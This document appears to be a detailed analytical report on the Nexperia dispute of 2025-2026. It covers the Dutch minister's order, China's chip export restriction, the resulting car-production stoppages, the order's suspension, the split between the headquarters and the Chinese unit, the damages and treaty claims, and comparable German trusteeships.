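If about 70% of Nexperia's 110 billion products a year came out of Dongguan, stopping all shipments from there would have held back roughly 1.5 billion chips a week. The real number was lower, because Dongguan also supplied customers inside China, and an export restriction presumably didn't affect them.

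Nexperia told its customers on 10 October that it could no longer guarantee deliveries, two days before the public heard about the order. ACEA, the European carmakers' association, warned on 16 October that stocks of Nexperia chips would last only a few weeks, while approving other suppliers' chips and building up their production would take several months. Karremans confirmed in the Tweede Kamer that carmakers' stocks would not last very long. Carmakers keep stocks small to save money, but the saving on parts that cost two cents was not worth the risk of a shortage.

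The chip shortage began to halt car production about when ACEA, the European carmakers' association, had estimated. On 28 October, 24 days after China's export restrictions took effect, Honda stopped its car plant in Celaya, Mexico, and it also cut production in the United States and Canada. In early November Honda expected to lose about 110,000 vehicles and 150 billion yen (roughly $1 billion) in operating profit because of the shortage. That sum is about half of Nexperia's annual revenue. Bosch, which builds control units for many car brands, reduced working hours at Salzgitter and Ansbach in Germany and at Braga in Portugal. At the end of October ACEA warned that European assembly lines might be only days away from stopping.

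From late October, the export restriction was no longer the only cause of the chip shortage, because Nexperia's headquarters stopped sending wafers to the Dongguan plant. Even a customer with an export licence could find that the plant had nothing to sell. This probably helps explain why Honda stopped production lines in Japan and China around the New Year, although China had been allowing chip exports for weeks.

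### What China was answering

China's Ministry of Commerce accused the Dutch government of improperly interfering in a company's internal affairs and blamed it for the disruption. China also claimed that the Dutch had used the Act unlawfully. The Dutch government included that claim in the questions and answers it published when it suspended the order. In its answer, it discussed the talks with China, the independence of the court and the American trade deal, but did not defend the order's legality.

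Unlawful interference is an odd reason for an export control. Karremans objected that governments shouldn't impose such controls without clear security grounds, and he had a point, since the diodes were no more dangerous on 4 October than they had been the day before. China was using its licensing power as leverage, but it is less clear which of the previous week's events it was responding to.

The Affiliates Rule of 29 September is the least likely trigger for China's export restrictions. It threatened Chinese-owned subsidiaries worldwide, and China answered Washington on 9 October with much broader controls on rare earths. Cutting off carmakers from a Chinese-owned chip company would have been an indirect way to punish the United States. The rule may still have influenced the decision, because anyone in Beijing who believed Washington was behind the Dutch order would have seen the rule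 and the order as a single attack.

The order better explains the Chinese export measure. The Dutch government told Beijing about the order on 30 September, and the measure followed four days later. Karremans was evasive about the connection at first. When Dassen said in the debate of 4 December that acting so soon had had large geopolitical consequences, the minister replied that it remained to be seen whether all of this was due to the order. Two weeks later, in his written answers to Oualhadj, Karremans stated that China had responded to the order with the export measure, and that this had caused problems in supply chains worldwide. The written answer deserves more weight because officials had time to check it and because it was more awkward for him to say.

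But the court had also acted before 4 October. It suspended Zhang on 1 or 2 October and, according to the minister's timeline, temporarily took decision-making powers from the shareholder at the same time. This supports Hennis's view that the first ruling already affected Wingtech's control. The proceedings were secret, but Zhang and Wingtech were parties to them and could have told the Chinese government.

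The order and the first ruling came within two days of each other, so the dates don't establish which one China was responding to, but its later demands are more informative. When Karremans suspended the order on 19 November, the Ministry of Commerce welcomed this as a first step in the right direction but complained that he had not revoked it. The ministry also called the court's ruling against Wingtech the key obstacle to a solution. In February 2026 China asked the Netherlands to create favourable conditions for settling Nexperia's internal disputes quickly, according to *Nexperia China meldet Durchbruch nach niederländischem Lieferstopp* (任, 2026), published on the state-run portal China.org.cn. The order was no longer restricting anyone by then, so the request was mainly about who controlled the company.

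China therefore probably acted because of the order and persisted largely because of the court. Van der Lee argued that the minister created a bigger incident by not waiting for the judges. Without the order, China might have reacted later or more mildly, but it would still have seen a Dutch institution take control of a subsidiary away from its Chinese owner. Vermeer was probably right that Beijing would not have cared much which institution did it.

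The restriction also counted against the minister's theory that mutual dependence made supply safer, since the Chinese government interrupted supply within days. Flach asked what such a fierce reaction showed about China's view of mutual dependence, and Karremans wanted to consult his officials before answering. Vermeer suggested that Chinese leaders also consider their position at home, and that honour and pride can matter more than Dutch calculations assume, which Karremans called a fair point.

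The episode doesn't refute the theory of mutual dependence, which is mainly about the long run. A country that depends on another for everything has nothing to offer or withhold in a dispute, and Europe at least had the wafers. But a government that relies on mutual dependence should expect the other side to accept losses for a few weeks if it thinks its opponent will give in first.

### Talks in three capitals

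Karremans spoke to China's commerce minister, Wang Wentao, on 21 October. The call brought no visible relief, and Honda stopped production at its Mexican plant a week later. Karremans was also in close contact with Maroš Šefčovič, the European trade commissioner, and told parliament that he and his officials had held more than 130 conversations about Nexperia with foreign governments.

Karremans described the European reaction as very broad understanding and support, and Šefčovič and several ministers did back him in public. Dassen said he was hearing other things behind the scenes. Van der Lee read out remarks the German finance minister had made after a visit to China, which Van der Lee thought didn't sound like full support. As far as Karremans knew, the remarks were general and had nothing to do with Nexperia. Germany had reason to be unhappy. A decision it had heard about only on the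 day was leaving its car industry short of chips.

The breakthrough came from trade talks between the United States and China. Presidents Trump and Xi met in South Korea on 30 October, and on 1 November the White House published a fact sheet on their trade deal. According to the Dutch government's summary, China had promised to ensure that trade from Nexperia's Chinese facilities would resume. The Chinese Ministry of Commerce said the same day that it would consider exemptions for exports that met its conditions.

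The Dutch government seems to have had little say in the terms. Karremans's timeline records that the arrangement became known through the White House fact sheet. In his letter of 19 November, his description of the exemption procedure still relied on news reports that his officials were checking. Although the dispute concerned a Dutch company, order and court, Washington had more to offer China. On 10 November it suspended the Affiliates Rule, which China wanted lifted for many companies besides Nexperia.

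At first, companies could ask China for exemptions case by case. Around 8 November, Šefčovič announced a simpler procedure, under which China would exempt any exporter who declared that the chips were for civilian use. A declaration takes much less time than an individual assessment. By 19 November, Karremans was cautiously optimistic because several sources had told him that customers were receiving Nexperia chips again.

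Van der Lee concluded that China's gesture followed from the deal between Xi and Trump, and that the Netherlands had no influence on it. Karremans conceded that the deal had certainly helped, but said China had given no formal explanation.

The timing supports Van der Lee. The Dutch order was fully in force when China agreed to let the chips out, so suspending it can't have been a condition for the first relief. But on 7 November Bloomberg reported that the Dutch were ready to give up control of Nexperia if chip supplies resumed. If this was true and Beijing knew it, the prospect of a concession may have made it easier for China to simplify the procedure. Three MPs asked the minister which parts of the report were correct, and Karremans referred them to his earlier letters and the debate, which don't settle the question.

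### The suspension of 19 November

Senior Dutch officials travelled to Beijing for talks on 18 and 19 November. Karremans told the Tweede Kamer that he had sent them with the suspension of the order to start a conversation about restoring the supply chain. He announced the suspension on 19 November.

His letter to parliament that day gave several reasons:

- China actually seemed to be allowing companies from Europe and elsewhere to export Nexperia chips.
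- The suspension would help the talks about a long-term solution.
- The court's measures were in place.
- Nexperia showed no sign of continuing the conduct that had led to the order, or of intending to.

He also said he was relying on China to keep issuing licences for all companies and countries, and on those licences leading to actual deliveries.

In the debate two weeks later he was more candid. He said he would not have suspended the order without the Chinese gesture, and that his only substantive reason was diplomatic. When one government takes a step, he explained, it expects the other to take one too. In his view the court's measures made it responsible to suspend the order, but they were not his reason for doing so.

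All three governments eased the pressure without giving up the instrument they had used:

| Government | What it did in November 2025 | What it kept |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Suspended the Affiliates Rule for a year | The rule itself, which returns if nobody extends the suspension |
| China | Granted exemptions and licences for Nexperia's chips | The licence requirement |
| Netherlands | Suspended the order | The possibility of reviving the order, and a duty to report transfers |

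A suspended order is presumably quicker to revive than a withdrawn one is to replace. Karremans told parliament that if he had withdrawn the order and the directors had then dropped their court case, he would have had to issue a new one. He would have had to justify that order from scratch, possibly with Zhang back in charge.

The reporting duty was limited. Nexperia no longer needed the minister's permission to move anything, and it had to report only moves between its own sites, whereas the original danger was transfers to a company outside the group. Karremans may have thought that the court-appointed officials would prevent those transfers. The duty was probably more useful for warning him if somebody started moving machines from Hamburg to Asia.

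### Exchange or retreat

Dassen considered the suspension a reversal because it came less than a week after the minister told the *Guardian* that he would do it all again. The timing was unfortunate, but the two positions are compatible. Karremans explained that he had meant he would intervene again if he learned that essential chip production was about to leave Europe. He could intend that and still think that the order had achieved its purpose by November.

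The suspension is best defended as a sensible exchange because the Netherlands gave up very little. The court's measures were still in force, and the remaining managers were unlikely to carry out the transfers they had gone to court to stop. The Netherlands also had good reason to want calmer relations with China, since trade between the two countries is worth almost €100 billion a year, according to Karremans. When Flach asked whether China's pork duties, which were hurting Dutch farmers, were connected to the affair, Karremans said he had no formal indication of that but couldn't rule it out. Vermeer asked what means of coercion the Netherlands still had. Karremans wouldn't discuss them in public and said the cabinet wanted to de-escalate.

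It is unclear whether the Netherlands got anything for its concession. China had already begun to allow chip exports under its deal with the United States. When the three MPs asked Karremans what he had obtained from the Chinese authorities to keep the original risks from returning, he answered that the talks were constructive and confidential. In his letter he mentioned only his confidence that China would keep issuing licences. China could easily break any promise it had made in private, because it still required licences and officials could delay the paperwork at any time.

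Critics can also point out that China imposed its restriction after the order, and that the minister suspended the order while the restriction was still in force. Other governments that consider intervening in a Chinese-owned company will have noticed this. The lesson for Beijing was more mixed. It seems to have wanted most to restore Wingtech's control, and Karremans couldn't do that because the court had taken that control away. He stressed to Chinese officials that Dutch courts are independent. That independence may have frustrated them, but it also kept the court's ruling, the more important of the two Dutch measures, from becoming part of a trade deal.

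On balance, the suspension seems to have been a concession that did little harm and had an uncertain benefit. Karremans retreated in the sense that he gave up, for diplomatic reasons, a power he had insisted on keeping for the public interest. But it is hard to name anything Nexperia lost as a result, and refusing to suspend the order would have put at risk the deliveries that had just resumed.

Kops and Dassen thought Karremans should have suspended the order much earlier. Dassen suggested that he could have done so as soon as the court had acted, and avoided the whole escalation. Karremans answered that the escalation was long under way by then. This is true of the ruling of 7 October, which came three days after China's restriction. An early suspension might still have shortened the crisis, but China's complaints about the court make it doubtful that this would have been enough, and the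 agreement with Washington was what got the chips moving. Suspending the order earlier would mainly have shown China and Europe's carmakers that the minister was trying.

### What became of the order and the licences

In December 2025 Karremans told Oualhadj that the cabinet was holding the order in reserve to preserve Europe's capacity for legacy chips in the long term as well. If the supply of crucial chips was threatened again, the cabinet would reconsider whether the order or another instrument was necessary and proportionate. He gave no more specific test.

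The plan could last only as long as the order, which was valid for at most a year. Unless the suspension paused that period, which seems unlikely for a measure with a fixed maximum, the order expired no later than 30 September 2026. The duty to report transfers presumably ended with it, since it had no other evident basis. The government doesn't appear to have announced an extension or a new order. When Nexperia wanted protection from Wingtech that autumn, it went back to the Enterprise Chamber rather than to the minister, and the Chamber imposed the new measures and fines of November 2026.

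A minister could still issue a new order, but only after judging it necessary on the facts at the time. That would be harder to argue than in September 2025, because Zhang has been suspended for over a year and Wingtech faces large fines for obstruction. It would be easier to argue if the court's measures ended and Wingtech regained its voting rights.

China still required export licences when parliament debated the affair on 4 December 2025. Karremans said then that many companies were telling him they had received licences, and that chips seemed to be reaching the market again. It is less clear whether the requirement still applied a year later, but if it did, it was no longer stopping all exports. In August 2026 Nexperia's Chinese unit said that it had delivered more than 40 billion chips to thousands of customers worldwide in eleven months, according to 任.

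That number comes from the company itself and is less impressive than it sounds. At the old rate, Dongguan would have shipped about 70 billion chips in eleven months, so the Chinese unit delivered a little under 60% of its former volume. Those months included the worst weeks of the export restriction and a long search for new wafers. Licences alone can't explain the gap, because the plant also needed wafers to make chips for export.

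Wang Wentao met the Dutch trade minister, Sjoerd Sjoerdsma, in July 2026. Li (2026), in *Beijing seeks chip stability and fair market access during Dutch trade mission*, reports that the meeting included calls for secure chip supply chains and wider market access, with Nexperia and the Dutch limits on exports of ASML's chipmaking machines in the background. That month, China and the Netherlands agreed to help the parties settle their business dispute through consultation. In the autumn of 2025, the two governments could restore deliveries by changing their own measures, but by the following summer a normal supply of chips depended on Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit reaching an agreement, which neither government could do for them.

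## The split of the company and the claims for damages

By the summer of 2026, Nexperia's headquarters and its Chinese unit had been operating separately for about nine months. The headquarters in Nijmegen still owned the Chinese subsidiaries but could no longer direct them. Each side was replacing the half of the production process it had lost, and the dispute had spread to courts in the Netherlands and China.

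### How the headquarters lost its Chinese subsidiaries

The managers in Dongguan stopped obeying the court-appointed officials, even though the officials had formal authority over them. Nexperia B.V., one of the Dutch companies the officials ran, owned nearly all the shares in the Chinese companies. In a statement of 22 May, Nexperia (2026) complained that the Chinese managers had ignored instructions, refused to pay other Nexperia companies, reassigned products in stock, taken company seals and opened bank accounts without permission.

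The seals were probably the most serious loss. In China, a company's official seal binds it much as an authorised signature does elsewhere, so managers with a seal and a bank account can hire staff, buy wafers and collect money from customers. The owner can dismiss them, but must then register their successors with the Chinese authorities and recover the seal, if necessary through a Chinese court. Nexperia's officials could expect little help from those authorities or courts, because they owed their position to a Dutch ruling that the Chinese government considered wrongful.

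The headquarters controlled the wafers and the computer systems. It stopped supplying wafers to Dongguan on 26 October 2025, according to China Daily's *Nexperia China bounces back with global launch after Dutch wafer ban* (2026). Evertiq's *Wingtech sues Nexperia leadership* (2026) reports that the headquarters said it did so because the Chinese side hadn't paid. In March 2026 employees of the Chinese unit also lost access to their accounts. The unit then set up its own system for orders, stock and bookkeeping and connected it to its main customers, according to Global Times' *Chinese court freezes Nexperia-linked assets* (2026).

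Each side blames the other for the break. The Chinese unit's chief executive said in August that the unit had been left with orders and customers but no wafers to process. Nexperia says the Chinese managers wouldn't accept wafers on arm's-length conditions, the terms it would set for an unrelated customer. It also says that wafer deliveries never stopped completely, according to All About Industries' *State intervention paused*.

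These accounts are compatible if the headquarters kept offering wafers for payment and the Chinese unit refused to pay. The unit probably stopped paying before the headquarters stopped shipping, since the headquarters could hardly have complained of unpaid bills on 26 October if the unit had been paying them. But stopping the wafers was a drastic response when customers were already short of chips. The headquarters could have kept shipping on credit and argued about the bills later, though the managers receiving the wafers no longer obeyed it and might never have paid.

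In its February 2026 decision, the Enterprise Chamber described a split between Nexperia's Chinese operations and its European and Southeast Asian ones, according to Just Auto's *Dutch court orders Nexperia probe*. The plants in Malaysia and the Philippines stayed with the headquarters in Nijmegen.

The two sides disagree about who is withholding financial information. Wingtech's auditor gave no opinion on the company's 2025 accounts, and Wingtech says it has had no access to the systems of Nexperia's companies outside China since September 2025. Nexperia says it sent Wingtech monthly figures and gave Wingtech's accounts priority over its own audit. It has asked its Chinese subsidiaries for figures and received no useful answer, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia says requests for China financial data met no substantive response* (2026).

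### Two supply chains

The Chinese unit began looking for wafers in the last quarter of 2025. The Next Web's *Wingtech sues Nexperia in Chinese court over Dutch government’s semiconductor seizure* reports that Nexperia, apparently meaning the Chinese side, reserved capacity with local suppliers for 2026 and sped up its testing of wafers from WingSkySemi, Zhang's factory in Shanghai. The court had suspended Zhang partly for making Nexperia buy far too many wafers from this factory, but the split that followed meant the Chinese unit now needed them.

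The unit also moved to 12-inch Chinese wafers, while Nexperia's European plants use 6-inch or 8-inch ones. The unit's head claims that a 12-inch wafer yields 2.2 to 2.5 times as many chips as an 8-inch one, which is consistent with it having 2.25 times the area. He told Yicai Global that the change had let the unit cut some prices without losing profit.

The progress of the new production is less clear. The unit announced small batches of simple components on 12-inch wafers in March 2026, and China Daily reported mass production in August. But a month later the unit's head told Yicai Global that it had gradually reached "risk production" in July and August, which means making chips before the process is fully proven. The Dongguan plant was still recovering. Most of the 40 billion chips the unit says it delivered in eleven months must therefore have come from existing stocks and other suppliers'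 wafers.

He expected the unit's three main product lines to have an entirely Chinese supply chain by the end of 2026. A plant in Wuxi was also making trial runs of products that Nexperia normally packages in Malaysia and the Philippines. If both efforts succeed, the Chinese unit will need only patent licences from the rest of the group.

The European side has the opposite problem, with wafers but too few places to package them. It is adding capacity in Malaysia, in the Philippines and at outside manufacturers, according to a November 2026 Evertiq report that gave no volumes or completion dates. Its partners include Tata Electronics, which is building chip plants in India, and the American wafer maker Polar Semiconductor.

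If Dongguan handled 70% of Nexperia's 110 billion products a year, the other plants handled about 33 billion. To package all 110 billion, those plants and the outside manufacturers would have to process more than three times as much as before. The European side needs less than that because it has presumably lost many customers in China. In May 2026 Nexperia expected deliveries to return to normal gradually over the year, but in November the officials were still adding capacity to make up for the disruption.

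Competitors have probably gained from this. Several makers of power chips expanded in 2026, and people in the industry told Yicai Global that these companies had probably taken over some of the Chinese unit's customers.

### The order in the administrative courts

Wingtech has claimed damages from the Dutch state and from Nexperia, and Nexperia has claimed damages from Wingtech. Anyone affected could also have challenged the minister's order.

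| Dispute | Forum | Legal basis | Sum | Latest known stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Challenge to the order | The minister, then an administrative court | Dutch administrative law | None; the aim is to annul the order | Unclear whether Wingtech objected |
| Wingtech against the Netherlands | International arbitration | Dutch-Chinese investment treaty | Up to $8 billion | Wingtech gave notice in October 2025 and said in May 2026 that it intended to start arbitration |
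| Wingtech and Yuching against Nexperia, its equipment unit ITEC and three managers | Dongguan Intermediate People's Court | China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law | CNY 8 billion (about $1.2 billion), provisional | Assets frozen in August 2026; further restrictions on 2 November |
| Nexperia against Wingtech, Zhang and two Chinese Nexperia companies | A court in Amsterdam | Breach of internal agreements and unfair competition from a separate supply chain | $2 billion plus interest | Wingtech had not formally received the summons on 4 November 2026 |

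Karremans wrote in his letter of 14 October 2025 that interested parties could object to the order. Under Dutch administrative law, objectors normally have six weeks to ask a minister to reconsider, and can go to court if the minister refuses. The order was delivered on 30 September, so that period ended around 11 November, about a week before Karremans suspended the order. It is unclear whether Wingtech objected. Just Auto reported that the appeal Wingtech filed on 26 November was against the Enterprise Chamber's rulings.

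Nexperia was best placed to object because the order was addressed to it. But from October its managers and the court-appointed officials had no reason to challenge an order that supported their side. Wingtech was only a shareholder, and Dutch administrative courts don't always accept that a shareholder's interest in a decision about the company is direct enough for it to object.

Without case law, it is hard to predict how a challenge would have gone. Taylor Wessing (2025) points out that the Act doesn't explain the minister's claimed power to block or reverse company decisions, and sets hardly any other conditions for using it. This helps the minister, because a challenger would have few conditions to say he breached. But Wingtech could have used Van der Lee's argument that the Act is about goods, not companies.

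Dutch civil courts generally treat a decision as lawful if nobody challenged it before the deadline, so a later claim for damages on the ground that the order was unlawful would probably fail. The Act separately provides compensation for damage caused by an order, but it is uncertain whether a shareholder could claim it.

### The treaty claim against the Netherlands

Wingtech doesn't depend on the Dutch administrative courts, because the Netherlands and China signed an investment treaty in 2001. The official text, published in Tractatenblad as *Agreement on encouragement and reciprocal protection of investments* (2002), lets a Chinese investor in the Netherlands choose international arbitration at any time after allowing six months for an amicable settlement.

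*Wingtech pursues international arbitration against Dutch state over Nexperia seizure* (Sterling, 2026) reports that Wingtech gave the Dutch government formal notice on 15 October 2025. The six months therefore ended in mid-April 2026. According to IO+'s *Chip dispute escalates* (2026), Wingtech was still saying on 11 May that it intended to start arbitration. It is unclear whether it has done so since. Sterling writes that the case would go to the International Centre for Settlement of Investment Disputes, part of the World Bank. The treaty also lets the investor choose a tribunal set up for the case under United Nations rules.

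The Netherlands can't avoid the claim by leaving the treaty. The treaty has been in force since August 2004, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Agreement on encouragement and reciprocal protection of investments* (2001). It renews automatically every five years, so it could next end in 2029, and existing investments would then stay protected for another fifteen years.

### What Wingtech has to prove

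Wingtech must show that the treaty covers its investment, that the Netherlands broke one of the treaty's promises, and that the breach caused the loss it is claiming. The first should be fairly easy to show, because the treaty protects shares owned by companies incorporated and based in China. Wolters Kluwer's *A Crash Foretold*, an article on a legal blog, considers Wingtech and its shares in Nexperia covered. Wingtech's ownership of Nexperia through Yuching could complicate this. If a tribunal treated Yuching as a company from a third country, a protocol to the treaty would protect the investment only if that country had no right to claim compensation itself, or had given up that right.

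Wingtech is likely to argue that the Dutch state expropriated Nexperia. The treaty allows expropriation only if it is in the public interest, follows domestic procedures, doesn't discriminate and comes with compensation. The treaty also covers "other similar measures", so Wingtech can make this claim even though it still owns the shares. But arbitrators usually require a substantial deprivation, meaning the owner has lost most of what makes its investment valuable, such as control of the company.

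The order alone probably doesn't support an expropriation claim. Wolters Kluwer doubts that one would succeed while the minister hasn't blocked any strategic decision, and Karremans suspended the order after seven weeks. The court's measures are a much better basis for the claim, because they have deprived Wingtech of nearly all its votes for more than a year.

Under international law, a state is responsible for what its courts do, so Wingtech can include the court's measures in its case. However, arbitrators are reluctant to overrule a national court unless the proceedings were grossly unfair. Wingtech could point out that the court first ruled without hearing Zhang, but the judges heard his lawyers within a week.

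The treaty also promises "fair and equitable treatment", which is easier to breach because an investor doesn't have to lose control. Arbitrators ask whether the state went against expectations the investor could reasonably have had when it bought the company. Wolters Kluwer considers this claim more promising, and argues that the minister stretched a law meant for war or similar circumstances. That argument relies on the Act's preamble, because parliament had already changed article 2 in 2004, long before Wingtech bought Nexperia. Even if the minister misread the Act, an ordinary legal error wouldn't be enough, since the arbitrators in *Gavrilović v Croatia* (2018) required something close to a blatant or malicious disregard of the law.

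The treaty separately forbids unreasonable or discriminatory measures against the management of an investment. The findings about Zhang make it difficult to call the order unreasonable. Discrimination is also hard to prove, because no Dutch minister had used the Act before, so Nexperia can't be compared with a similar company that has a Dutch or American owner. Still, Wingtech could point out that the ministry had discussed reducing Wingtech's stake before the first reports about Zhang's transfers arrived.

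Wingtech's weakest basis for a claim is probably the Dutch-Chinese treaty's promise to let investors transfer their investments home. In *Karkey v Pakistan* (2017), arbitrators applied a similar promise to ships that Pakistan had detained, so Wingtech could argue that this one covers machines and patents. But the treaty requires transfers to be made in a freely convertible currency at the market exchange rate, which makes sense for payments such as dividends but not for physical equipment.

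If Wingtech proves a breach, the Netherlands can't rely on a national security exception, because the treaty has none. It could plead necessity under general international law, but it would need to show that the order was the only way to protect an essential interest from a grave and imminent peril. This test is far stricter than the one Karremans applied under the Act, where an emergency he could imagine was enough. His claim that no other Dutch law would have worked would help the plea, but the Enterprise Chamber's removal of Zhang within two days would weaken it.

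### Why eight billion dollars is probably too much

The treaty sets compensation for expropriation at the fair market value just before the measure. Wingtech paid about $4.5 billion for Nexperia, which made a profit of $331 million in 2024. A claim of $8 billion would be about 24 times that profit, and Wingtech would still have its shares and, in effect, the Chinese part of the business.

It would also have to separate the damage done by the order from the damage done by other events that autumn. Techzine's *Wingtech demands billions from the Dutch due to Nexperia interference* reports that Hennis considers the full amount unlikely. He notes that the Enterprise Chamber acted almost immediately after the minister, so the Netherlands can argue that the court's measures caused most of the loss.

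Wingtech's accounts are a poor measure of the damage. The company lost CNY 8.7 billion in 2025, according to Yicai Global's *Wingtech Secures Freeze on Dutch Chipmaker Nexperia’s China Assets Amid Control Battle* (2026), but part of that was a one-off accounting loss, because it could no longer include Nexperia's foreign companies in its results. Yicai Global also links the dispute to a 93% fall in Wingtech's revenue, to CNY 2.1 billion, in the first nine months of 2026. That implies revenue of about CNY 30 billion in the same months of 2025. Nexperia's worldwide revenue for nine months of 2024 was only about CNY 11 billion, so losing it explains well under half of the fall. The rest presumably came from Wingtech's other businesses.

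Even so, the claim is not frivolous. Steffen Hindelang, a law professor whom Sterling quotes, thinks the intervention gives sufficient grounds for arbitration, though he won't predict the result. He adds that any state action at a company affects its value and raises doubts about whether the owner can sell it. Wingtech could plausibly win some compensation for unfair treatment, but an award near $8 billion would require the arbitrators to treat the order and the court's measures as one expropriation and to accept a high valuation of Nexperia.

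### The lawsuit in Dongguan

Wingtech's claim in China is for 8 billion yuan, about a seventh of its treaty claim. The court in Dongguan accepted it on 22 May 2026. The defendants are the two Dutch companies at the top of the group, the equipment maker ITEC, and three managers: the interim chief executive Stefan Tilger, the chief operating officer Achim Kempe and the chief legal officer Ruben Lichtenberg.

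Wingtech is suing under China's Anti-Foreign Sanctions Law, which lets Chinese companies sue people who carry out foreign measures that discriminate against China. Wingtech argues that the law covers both the minister's order and the Enterprise Chamber's rulings, as South China Morning Post's *Wingtech sues Dutch unit Nexperia* also reports. The company wants the defendants to reverse these measures or hand over all the shares in Nexperia B.V. free of charge.

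The managers can't do what Wingtech asks, because only the Enterprise Chamber can give Wingtech its votes back. They would break Dutch law if they ignored the Chamber's ruling, but they risk a judgment against them in China by obeying it. Lichtenberg also can't simply say that he was following a court's orders, since he is the chief legal officer, who, according to Taylor Wessing, brought the case against Zhang.

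A Chinese court can seize Nexperia's property in China, though it has no power over the Dutch government. In August 2026 the Dongguan court froze CNY 2.14 billion of assets belonging to Nexperia and ITEC, about a quarter of what Wingtech was claiming. The frozen assets include their stakes in five Chinese subsidiaries, probably the same five that Nexperia lost control of. The freeze lasts until August 2029, according to China Daily's *Wingtech seeks over $1b in damages from Dutch chipmaker Nexperia* (2026).

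Nexperia (2026) responded on 31 August that such freezes are routine and don't affect its operations, since it no longer controls those subsidiaries and they play no part in its business. This is true of its daily work, but the shares are its legal title to the Chinese factories and its strongest leverage in any settlement. If Wingtech wins the case and Nexperia doesn't pay, the court could presumably sell the shares or transfer them to Wingtech, which would split the company in law as well as in practice.

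On 2 November Wingtech received a second ruling, whose scope extends beyond China. According to Global Times, it forbids the six defendants to sell or dilute shares in Nexperia and its subsidiaries, or to dispose of certain patents and other assets. The court-appointed officials would therefore breach it if they issued new shares to an outside investor. Nine days later, the Enterprise Chamber responded by forbidding Wingtech to use the ruling to block such an issue.

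Also on 2 November, a court in The Hague barred Nexperia's Chinese unit from relying in the European Union on a Chinese judgment that would limit Nexperia's ability to enforce its patents and trademarks, according to Evertiq's *Nexperia sues Wingtech for $2 billion in damages* (2026). Nexperia B.V. is the registered owner of these rights worldwide. It could therefore try to stop the Chinese unit from selling chips in Europe that carry the Nexperia name or use Nexperia's technology, although customers who are still short of chips would object.

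### Nexperia's claim against its owner

Nexperia's own lawsuit became public in early November 2026. The company alleges that its Chinese entities have operated outside its control, under Wingtech's direction, since October 2025. It also alleges that they broke internal agreements and built a separate supply chain that now competes with the rest of the group. Nexperia puts the damage at $2 billion, about as much as its revenue in 2024. Wingtech rejected the accusations and the calculation, and said on 4 November that as far as it knew the court hadn't yet registered the case.

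Nexperia can point to real losses, including the $1.18 billion in its 2025 accounts, but its decision to stop supplying wafers will make its claim more difficult. The Chinese unit can argue that it built a supply chain because the headquarters had left it with nothing to process, and Dutch courts reduce damages when the claimant's conduct contributed to the loss. The result will depend heavily on whether the unit had stopped paying before 26 October and whether Nexperia had other ways to collect the money.

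Wingtech owns all of Nexperia, so any damages one paid the other would also stay within the same group. This applies both to the $2 billion claim against Wingtech and to the CNY 8 billion claim against Nexperia in Dongguan. The payments make sense only if the two companies are about to separate. Until then, the lawsuits mainly improve each side's position in talks about who gets which part of the group.

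Nexperia would probably have to collect any damages from Wingtech's interest in Nexperia, as with the Enterprise Chamber's fines. A large judgment could therefore lead to a permanent change of ownership, which the Enterprise Chamber can't order.

### Whether doing nothing would have cost more

Karremans justified the intervention by arguing that without it, Zhang's actions would soon have ended Nexperia's front-end production in Europe, and with it the last of the company's knowledge and capacity there. This is the most careful version of his claim, from the Dutch Ministry of Economic Affairs' letter of 19 November 2025. His broader statement that Europe would have lost all its capacity for this type of chip is harder to defend, because Nexperia has European competitors.

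The court's findings about Zhang's wafer purchases are still the strongest public evidence for it. Filling a factory in Shanghai with Nexperia's orders will sooner or later leave less work for the Hamburg factory, though the findings don't prove that Zhang meant to close it.

The split has since produced more evidence. The Chinese unit did roughly what Karremans said Zhang was planning, replacing European wafers with Chinese ones and reaching early production in less than a year. Zhang might have been quicker, because he would have had the European engineers' cooperation, or at least access to their data. If the Chinese unit's claims about the cost of 12-inch wafers are right, he also had a commercial reason to move production.

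The same evidence casts doubt on the word "soon". The Chinese unit had no European wafers and a strong reason to hurry, yet its new production was still at an early stage in August 2026. Zhang couldn't have closed Hamburg much sooner without running out of wafers. The factories were therefore probably at risk over a year or more, while the know-how was at risk immediately because he could have had it copied in days.

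The split has, however, been costly. Nexperia's one-off losses equal about three and a half times its 2024 profit. Honda alone expected the shortage to cost it about $1 billion, though China's export restriction caused much of that. Wingtech's shares lost more than 70% of their value in the first ten and a half months of 2026. The mutual dependence that Karremans wanted to preserve has also largely gone, because the Chinese unit is learning to do without European wafers.

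If Nexperia completes its new packaging capacity in Southeast Asia, European customers will depend less on China than they did before the order. But Nexperia's factories in Hamburg and Manchester have lost the Chinese plant that packaged most of their output, and will have to compete with a former partner that knows their products and customers and may have lower costs.

The removal of Zhang and of Wingtech's votes is a more likely cause of the split than Karremans's order, though the order may have made the split quicker and more bitter. If Karremans had done nothing and the directors had still gone to court, Zhang would probably have lost his job anyway, and the Chinese managers would have had the same reason to reject the officials who replaced him. Karremans also can't take most of the credit for saving the factories, because the court did more than he did to stop Zhang.

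Intervening was probably right if the alternative was to leave Zhang in charge, because Nexperia was likely to lose much of its European production, and perhaps a good deal of its money, to a company that he owned. How worthwhile the intervention was depends on what happens next at the Hamburg and Manchester factories. Both were still making wafers in the autumn of 2026, but they need enough packaging capacity and customers to stay open. If they close, Europe will have lost the factories in addition to the harm caused by the split.

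## What other European governments have done, and what changed after Nexperia

Karremans was the first Dutch minister to use the Goods Availability Act, but other European governments had already taken charge of foreign-owned companies at short notice. In 2022 Germany put the German businesses of two Russian state-controlled energy companies, Gazprom and Rosneft, under trusteeship. In April 2025 the British parliament passed an emergency law to keep British Steel's blast furnaces running against the wishes of its Chinese owner, Jingye.

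### Germany's trusteeships

Gazprom Germania was a Berlin company that traded gas and owned storage sites. On 31 March 2022, five weeks after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, Gazprom announced that it had given up the company. A little-known Russian firm had acquired control of Gazprom Germania and ordered its liquidation. Buyers from outside the EU need German approval to take over critical infrastructure, and the Russian firm didn't have it. On 4 April the economics minister, Robert Habeck, made the federal network regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, trustee of the company.

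The trustee could vote all the shares, dismiss and appoint managers, and give them instructions. Habeck achieved this with one order, while the Dutch case required action by both a minister and a court.

Habeck relied on the Foreign Trade and Payments Act, which lets the ministry restrict transactions or require particular actions for up to six months to avert a danger. The act doesn't mention trustees, so he was stretching an existing law, much as Karremans did later. In May 2022 the German parliament amended the Energy Security Act, which dated from the oil crisis of the 1970s, to allow trusteeships over energy companies and, as a last resort, expropriation. The ministry then moved the Gazprom Germania trusteeship under the amended act.

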